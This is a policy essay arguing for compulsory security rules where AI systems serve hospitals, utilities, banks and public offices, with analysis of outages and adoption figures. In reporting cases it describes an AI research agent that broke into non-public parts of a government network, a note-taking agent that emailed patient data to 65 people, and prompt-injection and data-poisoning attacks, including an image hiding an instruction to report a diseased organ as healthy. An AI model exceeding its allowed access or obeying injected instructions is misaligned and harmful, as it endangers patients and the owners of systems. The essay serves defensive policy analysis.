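# Public dependence on AI systems and the case for compulsory security in critical uses

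## The question, the basic terms and the argument in outline

Hospitals, banks, power companies and government offices increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Attackers can manipulate or disable these systems, and they can also fail without an attack. Should the law require security measures wherever such a failure could seriously harm the public? This policy question dates back to at least 2019.

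One European university hospital has an AI assistant in its electronic patient records that answers doctors' questions using the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and the medical literature. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a month's trial with 28 physicians, who mostly used the assistant to summarise records, look things up and draft notes. The hospital then opened it to staff generally. Over five months, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least once a week.

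If an AI system that reads patient records for doctors goes down one morning, the doctors go back to reading the records themselves, which is slower but was normal practice not long ago. Hospitals have already been through worse. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing over the internet, disrupted at least 10 sites of Britain's National Health Service, according to Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites*. Staff lost ordinary record systems, not AI, and went back to paper. A digital chief at one hospital trust thought patient care had probably suffered.

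An AI assistant that stays available can still do harm if somebody tampers with it. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians used an AI model to work through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve conditions. Without their knowledge, the model had instructions to steer them towards correct choices in some cases and harmful ones in others. With the hostile instructions, harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49% of the decision points that the experiment targeted, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the hostile instructions, 141 reported nothing odd about the AI. This was an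 experiment, not an attack on a working hospital, but it suggests that leaving the final decision to a doctor is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

The hospital and the company that built the model could each spend money to make either event less likely or less damaging. The question is whether they should be free to decide how much to spend, or whether at some point the public's reliance on such systems justifies a legal minimum.

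### AI systems and the people around them

An AI system runs calculations on an input and returns an output, which may be a label, a prediction, a passage of text or an action. In most current systems, the rules for those calculations come from a training procedure that extracts patterns from a large body of examples, rather than from people writing them by hand. The patterns are stored in a model. A large language model, the kind behind the hospital's assistant, learns from text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to other software so that it can open files, send messages or change records with little supervision.

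The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use. In December 2026 OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool supports clinical decisions, began offering US hospitals free deployment across their whole systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Here OpenEvidence is the developer, a hospital that accepts the offer is the deployer, and its doctors are the users.

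The same organisation can be both a deployer and a developer. The European hospital runs Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own premises, and it helped develop the assistant built around the model. The hospital can protect its own servers, but it had no say over the data used to train Qwen, which limits what any rule addressed to the hospital alone could achieve.

AI systems also affect people who never chose them. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a night in the life of "Susan", a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. Susan is working a shift she had asked not to work, because she could find nobody able to override the AI scheduling system. One of her patients, an older man whose accent the equipment cannot parse, throws a shoe at the screen on which an "AI nurse" is trying to discharge him. Susan knows that the software is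 there, but a patient whose doctor consulted an AI assistant down the corridor may never learn of it. Somebody who arrives by ambulance does not choose a hospital by its software.

*Dependence* here means reliance on a system whose loss would cause harm that the available substitutes cannot quickly prevent. Those substitutes, the people, procedures or other systems that could carry on the work, are the *fallback*. The 14,910 conversations at the European hospital are evidence of use, but the hospital depends on its assistant only if an outage would cause harm that the fallback could not quickly prevent. A *critical use* is one in which failure or manipulation could cause severe harm to many people, or irreversible harm to some. Many critical uses lie within *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems, such as power, water, health care and finance, whose disruption would seriously affect public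 safety, the economy or national security. But not every use within critical infrastructure is critical; planning a hospital's canteen menus, for example, probably is not.

### Security, reliability and safety

*AI security* is the protection of an AI system against deliberate attack. Security specialists usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Experts quoted in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) warn that an outsider could take over an agent working under a physician's supervision and use it to look up sensitive information and move through clinical systems. They are describing *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

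Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or with what it produces. A trade-press report by Behrends from a 2026 radiology congress in Vienna gives the example of an abdominal scan with an instruction hidden in the image, telling the AI to describe the organ, ignore any disease and report that all looked healthy. In a simulation summarised in Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, prompt injection led commercial language models to give clinically dangerous recommendations, and even models with advanced safety mechanisms were highly susceptible.

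Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. Behrends reports that attendees at the same congress heard how a single phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into letting an attacker in, forced a county's entire health service to go back to pen and paper for months. That attack hit computer systems in general, but an AI assistant running on a hospital's network would presumably stop working too.

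Each of these properties can also fail without an attacker. On 3 September 2026, three widely used AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, all went down in the same morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. The companies blamed a routing error, an infrastructure problem and an outage at a computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and public information did not confirm a common cause. This was a failure of *reliability*, which is how consistently a system works when nobody is attacking it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes another reliability failure, in which OpenEvidence returned a dangerously high drug dose during a University of Wisconsin study.

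A wrong dose can harm a patient whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it, but preventing attacks and preventing errors require different measures. A tool that fails on one input in ten thousand is very reliable under normal conditions, and a test on a few hundred typical cases would probably not reveal the failure. An attacker who discovers that input can supply it every time. Good reliability figures are therefore weak evidence of security, and a requirement to withstand attackers would not have prevented the OpenEvidence dosing error.

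*Safety* in the broad sense covers harm from any cause, including users' mistakes and things an AI system does that nobody asked for. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that a US health care organisation blocked an AI tool in November 2026 after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into it. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through an old recurring calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Patient information was exposed in Ontario and may have been in the US case, though neither involved an attack.

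The boundary is not always this clear. In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network, according to a Cloud Security Alliance account that Bettelheim cites. For the people running the network this was plainly a security breach, although nobody had attacked the AI system itself.

### Where the proposal came from

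Marcus Comiter made an early and influential case for compulsory security in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard and a fellow of the university's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter (2019) argued that AI systems have a kind of weakness that ordinary software does not. A conventional cyberattack typically exploits a bug, an error in the code that programmers can patch once they find it. Attacks on AI exploit limitations in the way the systems learn, which, in Comiter's words, "currently cannot be fixed".

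His main example is a stop sign. A self-driving car's model learns to recognise stop signs from thousands of pictures, by picking out patterns of colour and shape. The pictures may show signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but according to the Belfer Center paper, a finite set of examples cannot cover the endless ways an attacker could alter a sign. A few pieces of tape in the right places can disrupt the pattern, and the model may then mistake the sign for a green light. No line of code is wrong, so there is nothing to patch in the usual sense. Comiter also described *data poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns so that it misbehaves later.

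Comiter therefore proposed that regulators create "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the payment-card industry's security rules, and make them mandatory for government uses of AI and for companies selling AI to government. In the rest of the private sector, compliance would be mandatory for high-risk uses, where an attack would have severe consequences for society, and optional elsewhere, to avoid disrupting innovation. He did not consider every attack on AI bad, since people living under an autocratic government might attack its surveillance systems to protect themselves.

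Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI did not need a regime of its own, because AI models are software and their weaknesses are in key ways a subset of those that cybersecurity policy already handles. He wanted to bring AI into existing arrangements, starting with the ones outside researchers use to report flaws to a product's makers. He agreed with Comiter that no complete technical fix was in sight, and added that in some highly risky settings the right decision might be not to deploy AI at all. The disagreement is mostly about whether the rules should be part of existing policy or a separate regime. This affects what compulsion would mean in practice, since extending a rule that hospitals already follow is a smaller step than writing a new one.

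Comiter's leading examples were systems with one job, such as reading road signs. In 2026 a single general-purpose model may serve a hospital, a bank and a government office at once, and anyone whose text reaches the model can try to change what it does. A manipulated agent can alter a doctor's order as well as give bad advice about one. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 health-sector officials, conducted for the security company Imprivata, in which 28% of organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

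### The argument for compulsion

Put as a chain of reasoning, the case has five premises.

1. People and institutions depend on AI systems.
2. Attackers can compromise those systems in ways that no defence wholly prevents.
3. A failure can harm many people at once, including people who chose nothing.
4. The organisations able to secure the systems lack sufficient reason to do so.
5. Compulsory measures reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

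*Conclusion:* critical uses of AI should be subject to compulsory security measures.

A *compulsory measure* is a security requirement that law or regulation imposes, with a penalty or the loss of some permission for anyone who does not comply. Published guidance that a hospital may ignore does not count.

Premise 1 concerns dependence rather than use, so figures on how many people have an AI assistant do not show whether it is true. Premise 3 makes a hospital's problem a public one. Harm can spread because one system serves a great many people, or because many separate systems share a component or supplier and fail together, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*.

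Premise 4 is that part of the cost of an attack falls on patients and others who are not involved in deciding how to protect the system. Economists call such a cost an *externality*. If a hospital or a developer bore the whole cost, it would have good reason to pay for protection, and a law would add little except administrative work.

Premises 2 and 5 are in slight tension. If attacks on AI cannot be wholly prevented, organisations could not comply with a law that simply ordered them to prevent attacks. The premises are compatible only if "reduce the harm" includes making attacks rarer, catching them sooner and limiting the damage when one succeeds. On that reading, a hospital's ability to keep working without its AI assistant is as much a part of the subject as the assistant's defences.

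The premises also have to be true of the same use. An attacker might easily manipulate a program that writes advertising copy, and its maker might have little reason to care, but nobody is in danger when it fails, so the conclusion covers only critical uses. A reader could also accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion, for instance by holding that lawsuits or insurance would serve the same purpose at lower cost or, as Dempsey does, that some uses are too risky for AI.

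## What dependence on AI means and how it can be measured

An organisation depends on an AI system if no substitute could take over soon enough to prevent harm from losing it. How soon is enough varies with the job. A program that helps to send out ambulances needs a substitute within minutes, while one that proofreads annual reports can probably wait a week. A hospital can therefore depend on one AI system and not on another from the same supplier. It can also cope without a system for an hour but be in serious trouble by the second day.

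### Use, trust, habit and lock-in

Dependence on an AI system is measured by how hard it would be to do the work without it, not by how often it is used. A radiologist might run an AI tool on every scan and not depend on it, because she could still read all of them herself. A water company might run a flood-forecasting model only a few times in a decade and still depend on it, because nobody left at the company can do the calculation another way.

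Trust is the belief that a system's output is right, and people can depend on a system without trusting it. Susan, the fictional nurse in Wells and Park's account, did not need to trust her ward's scheduling system. The ward followed its schedules anyway because nobody could override them. Too much trust makes tampering harder to spot, but it does not show that anyone could not manage without the system.

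Somebody who opens a chatbot before thinking about a question has a habit. If the chatbot is down, they are annoyed but find another way within a few minutes.

Lock-in means that a contract, or the technical work of moving, makes it expensive to leave a supplier. It differs from dependence, because one hospital may owe five years of fees for a tool it could switch off tonight without harming any patient, while another may be free to cancel at any time but unable to run tomorrow's clinic without the tool. Lock-in still matters in a long outage because it delays a replacement.

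### A simple measure

The harm from an outage depends on how much the missing work matters and on how much of it the fallback can do. For each hour of the outage, take the harm that would follow if nobody did the work at all, multiply it by the share of the work that the fallback cannot cover, and add up the hours:

*H* = Σ *h*(*t*) × [1 − *f*(*t*)]

Here *h*(*t*) is the harm per hour of the missing function at hour *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the share that the fallback covers, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

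Suppose a hospital department must read 200 scans a day and does so with AI help. Its staff alone could read 150, so the fallback covers three quarters of the work. A two-day outage would leave 2 × 200 × 0.25 = 100 scans unread. The hospital then cuts staff, and those who remain could read only 80 a day without the AI. The same outage would now leave 2 × 200 × 0.6 = 240 unread. A survey of AI use would show no change, because the department still puts 200 scans a day through the AI.

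The number of unread scans is only a rough measure of harm, because staff would read the urgent scans first. If 100 of each day's 200 scans are urgent, the original staff could read all of those and leave only routine scans waiting. The reduced staff would leave 20 urgent scans unread each day, or 40 over the two days. The cuts therefore increase the backlog by a factor of 2.4 but raise the number of unread urgent scans from none to 40. In this example, the department depends on the AI for urgent work only after the cuts.

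Harm also continues after the system comes back. If the department can read 220 scans a day with the AI working, it can clear 20 scans a day from the backlog on top of the new arrivals. A backlog of 100 takes five days to clear, and a backlog of 240 takes twelve.

The fallback's share can also change during an outage, rising as a manager calls people in or falling as they tire. A replacement supplier that takes four hours to connect covers none of a three-hour outage. When an attacker manipulates a system instead of shutting it down, the fallback does not start until somebody notices. Most of the physicians misled in the experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues did not notice, so even a good fallback would not have been used.

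Of the two quantities, the fallback's share is easier to measure, because an organisation can switch the AI off and see what happens. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, recommends a drill in which a company temporarily removes its main model from a task. Employees should still be able to finish the task without asking for new access, rebuilding their instructions to the model or waiting for engineers. The harm per hour is harder to measure, because delayed diagnoses and late invoices have to be put on one scale, although for many purposes it is enough to count the urgent scans.

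### What the usage figures leave out

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in July 2026, and OpenAI's agents had 10 million users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

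None of these figures measures what users could fall back on without AI. Gallup's 16% presumably counts people who would lose ten minutes a day without AI the same as people who could no longer do their jobs. Similarly, a business that uses AI to write birthday messages to its customers counts the same as one that uses it to control a chemical process. The figures also leave out people who depend on AI without using it, such as a patient whose scan is waiting in the queue.

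People who ask a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice likewise depend on it if no doctor, helpline, lawyer or ordinary website could have answered in time. A national average would understate how likely that is at three in the morning or far from a clinic. A survey of dependence would have to ask something like, "If this tool stopped working tomorrow, how much of what you use it for could you still get done by the evening?" People might still guess badly, since few have tried doing without the tool.

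Usage figures set an upper limit on dependence, because a service that nobody uses, directly or through somebody else, cannot hurt anyone by failing. They also show where to look for dependence. But even if 900 million people use a service, concluding that society depends on it requires evidence of what happens when it is unavailable.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

An outage cuts users off from an AI system for reasons unrelated to how much they need it. This makes it a natural experiment, an unplanned event that lets observers compare life with and without the system. The best recent example is the Thursday when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed.

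The table takes the companies' incident records from Ticong and from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The times for Gemini come from *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor. Times are in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York.

| Service | Trouble began | Recovery | Company's explanation |
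|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | Routing error |
| Gemini | about 14:45 | about 15:15 | None; Google confirmed no outage |

Ticong calculated that the first three all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from when ChatGPT's began until Claude recovered. The period when all three were failing badly may have been shorter, because Xinhua reported that OpenAI applied a first fix at about 15:17 and later recorded another period of errors.

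Complaints in the US peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, adds 2,800 complaints about ChatGPT from India. These figures count only people who reported a problem, so the number affected was certainly larger. The failures also affected users of software built on the models, such as Cursor, a programming tool that relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic among others, according to Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions*.

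Gemini's outage is less certain than the others, because it attracted only about 500 complaints and CircleID found no matching event in Google's own service history. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest current model, seemed unaffected, according to Notebookcheck's report on the day. An organisation running a model on its own computers, as the European hospital does with Qwen, would presumably have noticed nothing.

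Reports in the days that followed did not establish a common cause. The evidence for one is strongest for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic had agreed in May to use the entire capacity of a SpaceXAI computing centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). However, Anthropic named no outside supplier, and one of its models had a separate 19-minute problem that began at 12:37, nearly an hour before Grok's outage.

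ChatGPT fits this account less well, since its trouble began more than an hour later and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region said to serve all three companies, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's incident history. People shut out of Claude and Grok may also have moved to ChatGPT and strained it, though nothing public confirms that this happened in 2026. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity went down on the same day and Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

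The cause of the outages that morning made little difference to a company whose fallback was another AI service. Claude had problems for 173 minutes. A firm that used it and kept ChatGPT in reserve would have had cover for only the first 80, even if it had switched instantly, because ChatGPT also had problems for the remaining 93. A firm with Grok in reserve would have had cover for seven minutes, and one with Gemini probably for nearly the whole period. These figures overstate the disruption because they treat each service as fully down, whereas the companies mostly recorded raised error rates and some requests still went through. The value of a reserve supplier depends on how likely it is to be working when the first one fails, which depends partly on whether the two share suppliers of their own.

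### Counting bad days

Ookla, which runs the complaint-collecting website Downdetector, looked at 471 days of US complaints, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted six disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). A day on which two of the services failed would count twice.

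Much of the eightfold rise in a year may come from how a disruption day is defined. It is a day on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily complaints, and Ookla took that median over the whole 471 days. This works for a service whose audience is steady. But suppose a service draws 100 complaints a day for the first 300 days, then becomes twenty times as popular and draws 2,000 a day for the remaining 171. The median is 100 and the threshold is 1,000, so every one of the last 171 days is a disruption day, even though each user is no more likely to have a problem than before.

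Claude looks rather like that imaginary service. It drew almost no complaints in early 2025 and had a steady flow only from the middle of July, after more than 190 of the 471 days had passed. Its median therefore probably falls among the quieter days of the months that followed. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude drew 314,996 complaints, or about 3,500 a day, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and it accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days. A threshold that counts 39 of the quarter's 90 days as exceptional is too low for the service as it is now.

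ChatGPT has the opposite problem. It drew 2,157 complaints on a typical day in April 2025 and 1,166 in April 2026, which suggests a threshold above 10,000. A day with 9,000 complaints would probably not count as a disruption day. ChatGPT had two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, although it also had the highest single-day total of the four AI services, with about 68,000 complaints on 2 December 2025.

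Without Claude, the complaint count for early 2026 falls from 51 to 12. Gemini, which was also growing fast, went from none to seven. ChatGPT and Copilot together had the other five, down from presumably six a year earlier, when Claude had hardly any. The rise therefore comes almost entirely from Claude and Gemini, the two services whose audiences were growing fastest.

ICTbusiness reports that Claude's bad days clustered around surges in demand, releases of new models and periods of instability, as its programming tools spread quickly. Services fail more often when demand exceeds their computing capacity, so Claude may have become less reliable. A moving median, or complaints per thousand users, would help to separate a rise in failures from a rise in the number of users.

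The companies also publish availability figures. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. Notebookcheck converts these to roughly eight and 13 hours of lost service. These figures aren't subject to the bias in the complaint counts, but the companies are reporting on themselves, and official notices regularly appear after users have begun to complain. The figures are also averages across many models and types of customer.

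Total hours of downtime also don't show how long each outage lasted. Thirteen hours lost in short outages would barely disrupt the scan-reading department, but a single thirteen-hour outage could leave urgent scans unread. An outage on 23 July 2026 affected some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services over nearly seven hours, and OpenAI (2026) traced it to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against attack caused a second wave of disruption.

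### Does society already depend on chatbots?

After the September outages, many commentators treated society's dependence on AI as settled. One example is ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, which quotes a warning that even short interruptions can have "cascading impacts across multiple teams". If society did depend on these services in the sense used here, losing three of them on a working day should have caused visible harm.

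Little evidence of harm from the outages turned up. IT staff at the University of Iowa said in a notice about the outages that they had not observed direct effects on campus users. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the event as economic harm to consumers and mentions no physical harm. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped, and joked that when Claude collapses "we have to write the code ourselves again", which is a workable fallback for programmers who still can.

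The AWS outage of October 2025, which made ordinary record systems unavailable at British hospitals, drew more than 315,000 US complaints, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. An obscure system that other systems depend on can matter far more than a famous one that people consult only when they choose to.

Still, the September outages were a weak test. All three services had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half, and most office work can wait that long. Gemini was mostly available. The July outage lasted much longer, but people could switch to another company's service. Neither event shows what would happen if all the main services were unavailable for several days.

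Some harm may also have gone unnoticed. A nurse who finishes her notes an hour late does not report it to Downdetector, and a company that loses a morning's work has little reason to announce it. Thousands of these small losses can add up to a large one that nobody records. But deaths or the failure of an essential service would probably have been noticed, because journalists were looking for them that day.

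In September 2026, most people could apparently do without the main chatbots for a morning. That counts against the claim that society as a whole already depends on them. The case for compulsory security requires only that particular institutions depend on particular AI systems, which may still be true. Many of those systems are not chatbots. A hospital's scan-reading software, for example, may run on the hospital's own servers, in which case it would have worked normally throughout 3 September.

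Organisations could easily keep records that would provide better evidence. If two similar hospitals, one with an assistant built on Claude and the other with one built on Gemini, had each logged how many notes, scans and discharges they completed every hour, they would have made a good comparison that day. The gap between them, compared with the gap on an ordinary Thursday, would be a direct estimate of the work that the first hospital's fallback could not cover.

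## Where essential services rely on AI

Few organisations publish records of how much work they do with and without AI. For most essential services, the evidence is a survey of the systems operators have installed, a general description of what those systems do or, occasionally, a public breakdown. An installed system's importance depends partly on the kind of model and on whether it advises people or acts by itself.

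Most of the older AI in essential services is narrow, meaning that each model does one task, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand or scoring card payments for signs of fraud. Engineers can check such a model against thousands of past cases because they know what a right answer looks like. The newer models are general-purpose. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, distinguishes them from narrow AI by their ability to adapt to context, reason over mixed sources of information, use other software and support partly autonomous work. A utility would struggle to list everything a chatbot does, as it could for a demand forecaster, because employees keep finding new things to ask it.

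Some AI systems give a person a score, draft or suggestion to consider, while others act before anyone can consider the decision, for example by declining a payment or moving a car. The difference shrinks when people accept nearly all the advice they get. The table gives typical consequences of losing each kind of system or missing its mistakes, though a particular hospital or bank may have different arrangements.

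| Use | Advises or acts | If it stops | If it is wrong and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | Advises | Radiologists read unaided and the queue grows | A stroke or tumour goes untreated |
| Warning that a patient is deteriorating | Advises | Nurses rely on their own observations | The patient gets worse and no alarm sounds |
| Writing up appointments | Drafts for approval | Clinicians type their own notes | A false detail stays in the record |
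| Balancing electricity load | Either | Operators go back to older software or manual control | Equipment runs closer to its limits than anyone realises |
| Spotting faults in pumps and pipes | Advises | Engineers inspect on a timetable | A failing pump stays in service |
| Screening payments for fraud | Often acts | The bank applies cruder rules, or holds payments | Thieves get paid, or honest customers cannot pay |
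| Sorting emergency calls | Mostly advises | Call-takers decide unaided | An urgent call waits behind a minor one |
| Driving taxis | Acts | Cars stop, possibly in the road | A car misjudges a hazard |
| Checking benefit claims | Either | Claims wait for staff | Eligible people lose money and may not know why |

### Health care

Health care has the best figures on AI adoption. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Predictive AI here means special-purpose models that sort patients into groups or give each one a risk score. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the most common use is predicting risks for patients already in hospital. It also reports that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used such models,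 compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

A deterioration alert, for example, can fail without staff noticing. It monitors vital signs and test results and warns staff when they resemble those of earlier patients who got worse. If the software stops calculating scores, staff may take the lack of alerts to mean that patients are stable. Someone has to check that the alert is still working and accurate, since a model can also get worse as the hospital's patients change. Healthcare Dive reports from the same federal survey that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after installation. That leaves about a fifth with no reported follow-up. ASTP adds that fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models, so some of the 79% may be checking only one of several.

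AI for reading medical images is also well established, particularly for brain and breast scans, according to a 2025 survey by the research company KLAS, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*.

Newer note-taking tools listen to an appointment and use a general-purpose language model to draft the clinician's notes. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals with record systems from Epic, the leading supplier, had adopted one by June 2025. But Epic's customers made up only 42.4% of the hospitals in the sample. Multiplying the two figures gives about 27% of all hospitals, plus an unknown number that use other record systems.

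A hospital can also adopt a tool that most of its doctors don't use. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a large academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians access on the same day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes were written with the AI's help. In a larger comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians with the tools and 6,770 without, covered by RheumNow, only 32% of users used them in more than half of their appointments. The tools saved time on paperwork, but the extra patients brought in only $167 a month per user. If AI note-taking stopped, these hospitals would probably lose few appointments, at least while clinicians can still write their own notes.

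Some headline figures for general-purpose AI include planned adoption as well as current use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* adds the 31.5% of hospitals that already had generative AI (models that produce text or other content) in their records systems to the 24.7% that planned to add it within a year. The total is therefore a forecast, and hospital technology projects often run late.

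Estimates for agents differ even more. Of more than 3,000 respondents to the 2025 KLAS survey, 17 mentioned agents and one organisation was using them. In the Imprivata survey that Bettelheim reported in 2026, 28% of organisations had agents in production. Agents spread quickly between the two surveys, but they may not have spread as quickly as these figures suggest. Counting the respondents who mention agents gives a lower figure than asking everyone about them, and the word "agent" can cover fairly ordinary automation. Imprivata also sells security products to hospitals, which gives it a reason to prefer a higher figure.

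A market-research poll of 120 health systems found that 68% used AI note-taking, after growth of 62% in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. The trend is probably real, but the sample is small, and the poll counts each system once regardless of how many of its doctors use the tool.

### Power, water, banks and public offices

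Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the broadest claims about infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*, a paper the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published on 3 December 2026 after a year of research. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that operators of critical infrastructure increasingly rely on it for their core operations. They add that AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in, and they want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too expensive.

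Utilities' adoption of AI has been compared to the way they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. They did so a little at a time and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. If they adopt AI the same way, they may come to depend on it without ever deciding to.

However, AI could be "becoming essential" whether operators depend on it slightly or heavily today. If they lost all their AI tomorrow, one grid operator might notice only slightly worse forecasts, while another might be unable to balance supply and demand by that evening. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how many control rooms let AI influence switching or load decisions, how often staff overrule it, and when they last ran a shift without it.

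Other accounts give a better idea of the range of uses, but not of how common each one is. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities use AI to balance load and detect unusual behaviour on the grid, while transport operators use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruption. OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, lists real-time load management, dashboards that analyse data from industrial control systems and, more recently, groups of agents that support decisions. A utility could probably do without a dashboard for a day, but losing real-time load management at the evening peak would be more serious.

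General-purpose models seem to have entered these control systems slowly. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes their official adoption in critical infrastructure as cautious and tightly controlled, because regulators watch these sectors closely. This is consistent with *Load-Bearing*, since a company can rely heavily on an old forecasting model while keeping chatbots out of its control room. But we can infer little about one kind of AI from evidence about the growth of the other.

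Robert M. Lee is more alarmed, writing in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to the equipment it affects. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells that kind of monitoring. He may well be right, and Dragos has access to more industrial networks than most researchers do, but an independent count would be more persuasive.

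Mistakes can also be worse in a utility than in a bank. Pendleton and colleagues say that when a bank's AI model fails, a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failure in a utility's control system could cut off power or water. The contrast is useful, but it somewhat understates the harm a bank's model can do, because a false alert is the mildest error a fraud model can make and the customer notices it straight away. A model that wrongly declined a tenth of all card payments on a Saturday would leave people unable to buy food or fuel. One that let fraud through would be harder to spot, because customers don't complain when a payment goes through. Banks have used special-purpose models to detect fraud for decades and usually keep simpler rules in reserve, so an outage may do less damage than a model that keeps running badly.

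For emergency calls, how call-takers use AI matters more than how many centres use it. AI can transcribe or translate a call, suggest how urgent it is, or answer non-emergency lines so that staff can take emergency calls. A call-taker who loses a transcript can still listen to the caller. But if the software translates "he can't breathe" as something milder, a call-taker who doesn't speak the language can't tell, and the ambulance may come later than it should. A service might therefore depend on AI for translation even though a person makes every decision.

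Government offices can use AI to pick out suspicious benefit claims, rank applications or draft decisions. A day's delay rarely hurts anyone, but a month's delay in paying a benefit can. Undetected errors are a larger worry. Someone refused a benefit sees the letter but not the risk score, and may not know there was anything to challenge. An official who checks only the claims the model flags will also miss any it wrongly passed over.

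### San Francisco's driverless taxis

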